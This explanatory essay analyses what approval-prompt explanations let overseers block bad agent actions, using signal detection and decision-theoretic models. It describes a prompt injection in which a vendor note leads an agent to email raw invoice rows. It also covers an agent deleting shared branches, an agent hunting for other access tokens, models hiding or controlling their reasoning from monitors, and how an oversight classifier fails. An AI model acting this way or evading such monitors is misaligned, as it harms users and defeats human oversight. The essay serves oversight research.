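# What an explanation must contain for an overseer to decide whether to block an AI action

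## The decision an overseer makes

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and step in when something is going wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into monitoring and intervening, and counts oversight as effective if it makes harms rarer or less severe. In one common form of oversight, the system stops before a single step, and a person allows or forbids that step.

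The systems that stop in this way are AI agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a system that combines a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, with software that can call and run external tools. A tool call is a request from the model to use one tool, for example to run a command, edit a file or send an email. An approval prompt is a message that pauses the agent and asks someone to allow or deny a pending call. Whoever answers it is the overseer, or reviewer. This is usually the user, but it can be a second model. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, and four relied at least some of the time on frequent prompts to the user.

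Along with the proposed action, a prompt can include reasons, evidence, predicted effects, sources and admissions of doubt. These count as explanation when they are there to help the overseer judge the action. An explanation is good if it leads the overseer to approve more of the good actions and block more of the bad ones.

### From request to answer

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, to fix a bug and check that nothing else has broken. The model looks through the project with read-only commands, which need no approval, then changes the code and proposes to run the tests. In the mode where the user reviews actions by hand, Claude Code then shows a prompt. The example prompt in Anthropic's documentation has the title "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, `npm test`, and a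 note that the command requires approval. The user can answer the question of whether to proceed in four ways: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; or no.

If the developer picks the plain yes, Claude Code runs the command and the model continues. A plain no ends the agent's turn, but if the developer types a reason with the no, the model receives it and keeps working. The two middle answers also affect later actions. "Don't ask again" saves a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project, and auto mode hands later reviews to an automatic classifier. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly. According to OpenAI, it prompts the user before it edits files outside its workspace or runs commands that need the network, and users can have an auto-review feature answer requests that would otherwise wait for a person.

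The developer now has to decide, but the screen is less informative than it looks. `npm test` runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "test", and an agent that can edit files could have changed that script a few steps earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and file systems, describes the same problem with `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises any code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports.

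Sometimes even the full contents of the command would not be enough for an overseer to decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an agent to reconcile some suppliers' invoices and then email only the totals to an outside auditor. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions. It follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to email that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is wrong because of where the file came from. An overseer can find that in the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps and may include its stated reasoning, its tool calls, their results and screenshots.

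### Four outcomes and two rates

An action is either acceptable or one that the overseer should block, and the overseer either approves or blocks it, so there are four possible outcomes. The overseer is right to approve a test run of a harmless script and to block an email that contains raw invoice rows. Blocking that test run or approving that email would be an error.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. If we apply these terms to an agent's actions, over-reliance is approving an action that the overseer should have blocked, and under-reliance is blocking one that was fine.

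Two rates summarise how an overseer does across many prompts. The unsafe-approval rate is the share of bad actions that the overseer approved. The legitimate-approval rate is the share of acceptable actions that the overseer approved. Hossain and colleagues report the two as a pair because an interface can lower the first simply by making reviewers reject everything. Invented numbers make the point. Let three reviewers each face 200 proposed actions, 100 acceptable and 100 bad:

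| Reviewer | Legitimate-approval rate | Unsafe-approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Judges from the bare prompt | 80% | 40% | 70% |

A reviewer can avoid approving any unsafe action by blocking everything, but then the agent is useless. Approving everything lets all legitimate actions through, but has the same effect as having no reviewer.

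The share of correct decisions depends heavily on how many of the actions are bad, so it is a poor substitute for the two rates. If only 10 of the 200 actions were bad, a reviewer who approved everything without reading the prompt would be right 95% of the time, while the third reviewer, with the same two rates as before, would be right 79% of the time.

### Telling actions apart, or moving the threshold

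Now give the third reviewer an explanation with each prompt. It might help the reviewer tell good actions from bad. It might also only make the reviewer readier to say yes to everything, or readier to say no. Continuing the invented example:

| What the reviewer sees | Legitimate-approval rate | Unsafe-approval rate | Correct decisions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
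| Prompt plus telling evidence | 90% | 20% | 85% | 2.1 | −0.22 |
| Prompt plus reassuring text | 90% | 58% | 66% | 1.1 | −0.74 |
| Prompt plus alarming text | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.1 | +0.29 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty. Imagine that every action strikes the reviewer as more or less safe. Good actions tend to look safer than bad ones, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer draws a line somewhere and approves whatever falls on the safe side of it. The quantity *d′* ("d-prime") measures how far apart the two groups look. The quantity *c*, the criterion, measures where the line is; with the signs used in the table, a negative value means a leaning towards approval. With *L* for the legitimate-approval rate and *U* for the unsafe-approval rate,

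*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*L*) − Φ⁻¹(*U*)  and  *c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*L*) + Φ⁻¹(*U*)],

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For the bare prompt, 80% becomes 0.84 and 40% becomes −0.25, so *d′* is about 1.1. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would give infinities. The usual repair, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for tests of checking skill, is to add half a case to each count (and one to each total). Under that correction the reviewer who blocks everything gets a *d′* of zero, as does the one who approves everything.

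Either rate alone would mislead, because the reassuring text matches the evidence on good actions approved, at 90%, and the alarming text matches it on bad actions approved, at 20%. Only the evidence improved both rates, and only the evidence raised *d′*. The alarming text also leaves the share of correct decisions at 70%, although the reviewer now blocks twice as many good actions as before. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism of research on human-AI interaction in general, arguing that accuracy and agreement with the AI do not show whether a design has moved people's threshold.

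Language models acting as overseers have shown a shift of this kind. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's criteria or broke exactly one. When a recommendation was faulty, the overseers could always see a customer review that exposed the fault. Each recommendation came with either no written account of how it had been checked or an account that varied in detail, up to a criterion-by-criterion walkthrough. When the reviews weren't labelled by restaurant, overseers wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations without an account and 60% with the most detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but *d′* did not fall (2.42 without the account, 2.66 with it), so the models had become more suspicious but no worse at telling good recommendations from bad. Three of the five models produced most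 of the shift. The test was also poorly suited to detecting an improvement, because the overseers caught about 99% of the errors even without an account.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated both quantities across ten datasets of people taking AI advice. The four datasets that included explanations showed no clear overall pattern in either quantity.

An overseer who approves too many actions may do better with a stricter threshold, and the right threshold depends on how common bad actions are and how much harm each kind of error does. But an instruction to be more careful might move the threshold just as well as an explanation. An explanation can also give the overseer information about the specific action under review, which a general instruction cannot.

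### Trust, satisfaction and confidence

Many experiments also ask people to rate their trust in the system, their satisfaction or their confidence; 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected such ratings. A single trust rating at the end of a session cannot show whether the person treated good and bad actions differently, because it covers both. If it reflects anything about the decisions, it is probably the person's general readiness to approve actions. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, people who trusted the AI more also agreed with its advice more (a correlation of 0.425), which helps only when the advice is right.

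An explanation can also raise confidence without improving performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles first alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation as well. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding the explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations, but neither their acceptance of advice nor their confidence changed significantly. Eye tracking suggested that they looked at the explanation instead of the shift plan they were supposed to judge.

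People's ratings of an explanation sometimes match how well they perform with it. When Cohen and colleagues switched to verbal logic problems, explanations written by a language model got the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust, and also produced the best accuracy, 72.5% against 48.5% for the AI's answer alone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests when to expect this. Its 200 participants predicted a simulated AI's decisions from explanations of varying correctness, and their self-reported ratings matched their actual skill only in the group whose explanations were fully correct. An overseer rarely knows whether an explanation is fully correct, so these ratings are least informative in the cases where one would want to rely on them. Ratings of confidence in each decision are more useful, provided the researcher checks them against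 whether that decision was right.

### Advice, pending actions and finished work

Direct experiments on approval prompts are recent, and much of the older evidence comes from neighbouring tasks in which people judge something else.

An AI that gives advice suggests an answer to a question the person could also try to answer alone, such as whether a skin lesion is cancerous or a video is fake. In 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. This order permits a stricter definition of reliance that counts only the cases where the two answers differed, since a person who already agreed with the AI may not have relied on it. Answering first also affects how people respond to advice. Berger and colleagues found that people adopted correct advice only 34% of the time when it contradicted their first answer. The developer looking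 at `npm test` has no first answer to defend, so this reluctance to switch is probably a poor guide to how often overseers block good actions.

The overseer has to judge a pending action's effects and whether the user allowed them, which is different from judging whether an answer is correct. The reconciliation in report.csv could be flawless even though the email is forbidden. The overseer can still prevent harm by blocking the action, but may be unable to undo it after approving the action.

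A reviewer can check finished work by running a program or looking up a report's sources, and can repair one part while keeping the rest. The reviewer can still miss a bad part or change a good one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts correcting an unsupported statement as a hit and changing a true one as a false alarm, which correspond to blocking a bad action and blocking a good one. But if the agent deleted files or sent messages while working, the review comes too late to stop that.

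Findings about discrimination therefore transfer between these settings better than findings about thresholds. If a certain kind of evidence lets people spot a wrong diagnosis or a faulty program, there is some reason to expect similar evidence to help an overseer judge a pending command, as long as the overseer has the time and skill to use it. People's threshold for approving something depends much more on the stakes, on habit and on how often they encounter bad cases.

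## Why a faithful explanation may not help the overseer decide

Many explanations that accompany an AI's proposal describe how the AI arrived at it. An overseer who reads one learns something about the AI but may still not know whether the action is safe to allow. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people, have separate terms for the qualities involved.

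### Faithful, plausible, actionable

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reports the process that produced the AI's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Many papers had conflated the two or not said which they meant. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this dangerous because a judge, for example, might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the model's reasons, and take that account to be true. They also argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. They wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the process it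 describes and so leaves something out.

Actionability is how much an explanation improves the overseer's choice between approving and blocking. The two approval rates measure it, but they don't show how the AI reached its output. A faithfulness test checks the explanation against the model's behaviour and doesn't require an overseer.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg invented an example in which a system highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. The system actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong, so the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached the answer. But users would find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they would accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

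Explainable AI also uses "actionable" to describe an explanation that tells people what they could change to get a different outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing but has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact bars admission. A language model truthfully explained that the assets were too high, but if the family brings them under the limit and reapplies, the agency will reject it again because of the home. Of the 17,859 explanations from 20 models that gave at least one reason in full for a denial with several causes, 37% would have left the applicant still denied. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did no better than chance at finding these explanations, but a strong language model could find them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. These figures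 don't apply to overseers, who have to make a decision rather than get one changed, but an overseer can also be given a true reason that doesn't help.

### One deletion, four explanations

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Some exist only on the user's machine, and others are on a server the whole team may share. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked some out by a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their machine.

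Now add some invented details. The agent went by the branches' names, and its pattern matches 14 branches. Three of them contain a colleague's work that exists nowhere else, which the agent did not check. The explanation beside the command might give a reason for the choice, a list of effects compiled by other software, or both:

| | Reason for the choice | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful and useful | The names matched a pattern for old work | Deletes 14 branches from the shared server; 3 contain work that exists nowhere else |
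| Faithful but useless | You asked for a clean-up, so I listed the branches and picked those whose names matched a pattern for old work | (none given) |
| Unfaithful but useful | Nobody has changed these branches for six months | Deletes 14 branches from the shared server; 3 contain work that exists nowhere else |
| Neither | Nobody has changed these branches for six months | Deletes 14 branches; all the work in them exists elsewhere |

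The explanation that mentions no effects is accurate and conceals nothing. The agent never looked for unsaved work, so the colleague's three branches played no part in its choice, and a faithful account of that choice would not mention them. But the same explanation would fit a deletion in which all the work was safe, so an overseer cannot use it to tell the two apart. Because the plan sounds reasonable, the explanation may also make the overseer more willing to approve both. Anthropic counts honest mistakes about how far an action's effects reach among the reasons agents do dangerous things. In those cases the agent itself lacks the fact the overseer needs, so a more candid account of its reasoning would not supply it.

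If an explanation gives a false motive but describes the effects correctly, the overseer still has good grounds to block the deletion. The false motive does harm only if the overseer relies on it, for instance by deciding that losing three branches matters little because nobody has touched them in six months.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) holds the stricter view that an explanation must be faithful to be actionable, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, though faithfulness alone is not enough. Yet it also recommends treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, and an argument can be sound even if it isn't what led the model to its answer. The more defensible requirement is that whatever the overseer relies on must be true. For the deletion, that means its stated effects, which the overseer can confirm without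 knowing the agent's motives. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further and argues that explanations help only insofar as they let a person verify the AI's answer.

The overseer cannot tell from the text alone which row of the table applies, because the explanation that is wrong about everything looks as informative as the one that is right about everything. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

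### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Most of the tests concern chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns models against two ways of being unfaithful: stating reasons they did not use, and leaving out reasons that mattered.

The classic test looks for omissions. A researcher asks a question, then asks it again with an addition that should make no difference, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues suggested wrong answers and reordered multiple-choice options. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*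 (2026) recounts that both changes could alter a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. Those models are now obsolete, but in 2025 a team at Anthropic ran hint tests on reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. According to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), even these models often acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time when they had relied on it.

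Hint tests have a weakness, though: as models get better they stop falling for the hints, and the test has less and less to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore started from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They asked 18 models questions drawn from real datasets, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer to a similar question in which one or two details were different. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. With *A* for the accuracy of these predictions, the score is

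(*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. If they raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 9/30, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations therefore contained information about how they decide, although most of the predictors' mistakes remained. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictor models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 faced a traffic dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

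This is the best evidence that models' explanations are partly faithful, but it doesn't show that they would help someone decide whether to approve or block an action. An overseer might learn from an explanation that the agent will delete any branch with an old-looking name, and correctly predict its next action, but still not know whether these 14 branches matter.

Models sometimes also omit causes of their answers when no hints have been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a model chose two shows from a list of 14 and wrote a story about them. Its reasoning didn't mention the main cause of its choosing *Phineas and Ferb*, which was the show's place in the list. The model chose the show 30 times out of 30 when it came first and 4 times out of 30 when it came last.

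An agent's reasons can also fail to support its own conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a poker agent that put its chance of winning a hand at 42%, when it needed only 16.7% to break even. The agent restated a rule under which it should have raised, but then called. The paper reports 218 cases in which an agent misapplied a rule it had just stated, nearly always by being too cautious. Yet the agents' final conclusions differed from their moves in only 1.4% of 1,261 decisions. An overseer gains little from a conclusion that matches the action, because the approval prompt already shows what the agent intends to do. The steps that are supposed to justify the conclusion would be more useful, but they are less reliable.

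How much an overseer should trust a model's reasoning seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right, and other findings that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An overseer deciding whether to allow a command can't easily tell which is happening. Developers' disclosures don't help much, since no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

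### What the effects leave out

A list of effects does not include what the agent is trying to do. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent ran into an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Searching a file changes nothing, but whether the search should worry the overseer depends largely on what the agent means to do with any token it finds.

Motive matters less when deciding whether to block the deletion. Anthropic's position is that overseers should block dangerous actions whether the cause is overeagerness, an honest mistake, planted instructions or a goal of the model's own. But the cause affects what the overseer should do next. If the agent misunderstood, a correction may be enough. If it is following instructions that someone planted in a file, its next proposal is suspect too, and the overseer should probably end the session.

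*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems that think in human language give people a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, though the method is imperfect and the opportunity may not last. Other AI models, acting as monitors, now do much of the reading. Researchers judge how well this works by an agent's monitorability, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as how far one can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning can serve this purpose without being completely faithful, as long as it reveals what the monitor is looking for. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were still hard to monitor because they left out key factors.

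There is some evidence that better reasoning text improves monitoring. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. After this training, monitors that read the reasoning predicted unsafe responses better. This result doesn't measure how much worse a monitor would perform if it saw only actions, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

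However, models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Models can increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. If reasoning is most faithful when the model needs to write it down, this makes reading it a less reliable way to oversee the model. Models are also gaining control over what they write. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that they were surprisingly poor at this, which it called good news. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that this control can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training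 on text written by other models. Better basic training also improves the reasoning that models do without writing it down. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's full report, likewise found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

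### Who writes the explanation

An agent is best placed to report its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain a model's answers, using only models that had given the same answers. The original model's explanations were still a better guide to what it would do, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an observer lacks.

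A second model that explains an agent's action is not necessarily more critical of it, either. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports a test in which three language models were asked to explain an agent's actions in 20 cases where the action was demonstrably wrong. Two of the models each fluently justified the action in 16 cases, and the third did so in 19. The sample is small and at least two of the models are old, but the researchers' diagnosis is plausible. They think the models justified the actions instead of questioning them because the request invited a coherent justification. A second model asked to write a rationale may therefore lack both the agent's knowledge of itself and a reviewer's scepticism.

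The alternative is to show the overseer a record of what the agent did, without anyone's account of it. Anthropic chose this for auto mode's classifier, a language model that reviews only the riskier actions. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose, the results that tools return, and the descriptions attached to the calls. For example, a person reviewing `npm test` sees "Run the test suite" above the command, but the classifier gets just the command.

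Anthropic withholds the agent's prose so that it cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, for instance with a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also withholds tool results, because they can contain planted instructions, which cannot affect the classifier if it never receives them. In the case of the supplier invoices, the classifier would not receive the vendor's note that misled the agent, but it should still receive the call that copied the raw rows into report.csv and the user's request to send only totals.

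If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent moves to cancel job abc123, a classifier that cannot see tool results cannot check whether the agent found that identifier in a search or made it up. A human overseer is probably less likely than a model to follow an instruction hidden in a file, so there is less reason to hide tool results from people, and hiding them would remove useful evidence.

Anthropic also tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, and the classifier did worse on a set of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier let the fewest dangerous actions through, but without the user's messages it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. Because it added the agent's messages and the tool results together, the agent's arguments may not have caused the drop in performance.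 Anthropic also suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read.

The classifier version that Anthropic adopted approved 17% of the 52 overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a deletion or an overwritten history, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a forced overwrite that the user never mentioned. Asking the agent for its view would be a poor remedy, because the agent could claim that the user had consented, and Anthropic removed the agent's prose to keep out that kind of argument.

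## When information changes a decision

An overseer is rarely certain whether an action is harmful and has to decide anyway. How likely harm must be before blocking makes sense depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the action is harmful, *H* the cost of approving a harmful action, and *B* the cost of blocking a good one, such as delay and unfinished work. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, approving then costs *pH* and blocking costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is cheaper when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

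*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If approving a harmful action is as bad as blocking a good one, the overseer should block an action when its probability of harm exceeds 50%. If approving a harmful action is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the overseer should block an action even if it is 94% likely to be fine.

Medicine has had the same rule for decades, in a model by Pauker and Kassirer that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues rederive in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). A doctor unsure of a diagnosis should treat the patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is the good treatment does a sick patient and harm is the damage it does a healthy one. For an overseer, blocking an action corresponds to treating the patient. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians have not used the model widely, because its thresholds have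 looked implausibly different from the ones doctors apply in practice. Overseers may find it just as hard to put numbers on the benefits and harms of blocking. Even with rough estimates, though, the rule shows what kind of information could matter.

### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, *H* is 20 and *B* is 1. An overseer who knows only this should approve everything, since 2% is below the 4.8% threshold. The expected loss is then 2 × 20 = 40 per 100 actions, compared with 98 if the overseer blocks everything.

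Suppose the overseer can also check for a warning sign, such as a command that will delete files outside the project folder, that appears in 60% of harmful actions and 10% of safe ones. Of 100 actions, an average of 1.2 harmful ones and 9.8 safe ones will show the sign, so the probability of harm when it appears is 1.2/11, or 10.9%. The overseer should block these actions. When the sign is absent, the probability falls to 0.9%, and the overseer should approve. The expected loss is 9.8 from the blocked safe actions and 16 from the 0.8 harmful actions that get through, for a total of 25.8.

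The saving, 14.2 per 100 actions, is the value of the information: the expected loss from the best decision without it, minus the expected loss from the best decisions with it. Other information could be worth nothing:

| What the overseer can see | Probability of harm when it is present | Best response | Loss per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the harm rate | – | Approve | 40 |
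| Sign in 60% of harmful and 10% of safe actions | 10.9% | Block | 25.8 |
| Sign in 60% of harmful and 30% of safe actions | 3.9% | Approve | 40 |
| Fluent rationale, equally common in both | 2% | Approve | 40 |

The sign that appears in 30% of safe actions is informative because it nearly doubles the probability of harm, to 3.9%. That is still below the threshold, so the overseer should approve the action as before. Blocking whenever this sign appeared would raise the loss to 45.4. The fluent rationale doesn't change the probability of harm.

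With these losses from wrong decisions and this harm rate, a sign justifies a block only if it is at least about 2.5 times as common in harmful actions as in safe ones. The first sign justifies a block because it is 6 times as common, but the second is only twice as common. Reassurance can't help an overseer who would have approved anyway, unless its absence serves as a warning. It can help an overseer who would otherwise block, because it can keep them from blocking a good action.

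The overseer in the example still approves 40% of the harmful actions. Each of those approvals is the right choice given what the overseer can see, even though it turns out badly. Fok and Weld make a similar distinction, and prefer to judge people's reliance on AI by whether those people followed the better strategy rather than by how each case turned out. The overseer would need better evidence to prevent the remaining harm, because being more careful with the same evidence would not help.

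Reading also takes time. If looking for the first sign adds 0.1 to the loss per action, the total loss is 35.8, which is still less than the loss from approving actions unread. At 0.2 per action the total is 45.8, and the overseer would do better not to look at all. The break-even point is 0.142 per action. A longer explanation might therefore leave the overseer worse off even if it contains better evidence.

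The value of a piece of information also depends on the stakes. If *H* rises from 20 to 30, the threshold drops to 3.2%, and the sign that was useless before now justifies a block. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) give a computer-checked proof of the general result that information has value only if the decision-maker might learn something that would make a different action better.

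Shah and colleagues then applied this to chest X-rays. An AI classifier estimated the probability of a condition, and a radiologist's opinion served as the additional information. Five radiologists and five conditions gave 25 combinations. When a missed condition and a false alarm counted as equally bad, the opinions that improved the prediction most also tended to be the most valuable to the decision in all 25 combinations. They then kept the same images and opinions but treated false alarms as five times as bad as misses. This moved the threshold to 83%, and the classifier's estimates were rarely near that level. In 18 of the 25 combinations, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated value in any case. Even among the cases where the radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the opinion had no estimated value in 97%.

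### What people could gain and what they do gain

These calculations assume an overseer who knows how common each sign is and always acts on it correctly. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses this ideal reasoner as a benchmark for real people. It defines the theoretical value of explanation as how much better the ideal reasoner decides when it sees all the evidence in each case than when it knows only the base rates. This value is the same for every explanation because it is the most that any explanation could improve decisions on the task. A second measure subtracts the part of this improvement that people already achieve without an explanation. The behavioural value is the difference an explanation makes to real people's decisions, ideally measured in a randomised experiment.

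Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed entirely from the evidence and the AI's answer adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can help only someone who can't extract everything the evidence contains, which is usually true of people. Highlighting the relevant part of a long document can save effort, and seeing what the AI relied on may help a person judge whether its answer is right. But the person needs some prior idea of how the evidence, the AI's answers and the truth are related. Someone with no such idea could benefit only from an explanation that directly provides information about the truth, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

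An approval prompt is different because the overseer often doesn't have the evidence. The prompt for `npm test` doesn't include the script the command will run, and the prompt to email report.csv doesn't show where the rows came from. An explanation that supplied those facts could improve even an ideal reasoner's decisions.

Guo and colleagues applied the measures to two earlier studies. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with help from an AI's prediction. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges for all three overlap. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is deceptive, so most of the benefit probably came from something else. Fok and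 Weld suggest that people likely gained by following the AI more often. In this study and others like it, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised their scores.

In the second study, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people whether product reviews were positive or negative. None of the four kinds of explanation they tested changed accuracy by more than 2 points. People could already do this task well from the text, and the explanations contained almost nothing that people had missed when deciding unaided. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure, though they worked this out only after the study was run. The lesson is still easy to apply, by first recording what people decide without an explanation and then looking for information that would correct their mistakes.

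### Explanations that let people check

Fok and Weld propose a simpler criterion, that explanations help only insofar as they let a person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, the person only has to trace it, and experiments with mazes have found that this can help. The AI can then be useful even if it is wrong more often than the person, since the person can spot its failures and solve those mazes alone.

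The same type of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader doesn't need to check anything else. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader has learned little, because the rest of the review may call the film terrible. For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation would be enough, because the answer depends partly on events that haven't happened yet and on circumstances that neither the AI nor the judge can observe.

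Fok and Weld think that most tasks are more like the film review or the defendant than the maze. They list 29 experimental tasks from earlier research and judge that the explanations allowed verification in only five. In those five, people with the AI's explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three the AI's answer and a confidence score worked without any explanation. This pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld devised the theory to explain results that were already published, so the list supports it less strongly than a successful prediction would. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design guidance, adopts the idea but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

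An explanation that allows only partial verification can still help, since seeing 90% of the path through the maze saves most of the work. A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. What the explanation must show also depends on the question. If a person wants to know which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect the path to the AI's chosen exit to be of little use, because the person would need to see the shortest path to each. By the same reasoning, an overseer deciding whether an agent's deletion is acceptable needs to see its effects. To decide whether it is the least destructive way to do the job, the overseer also needs to see the alternatives.

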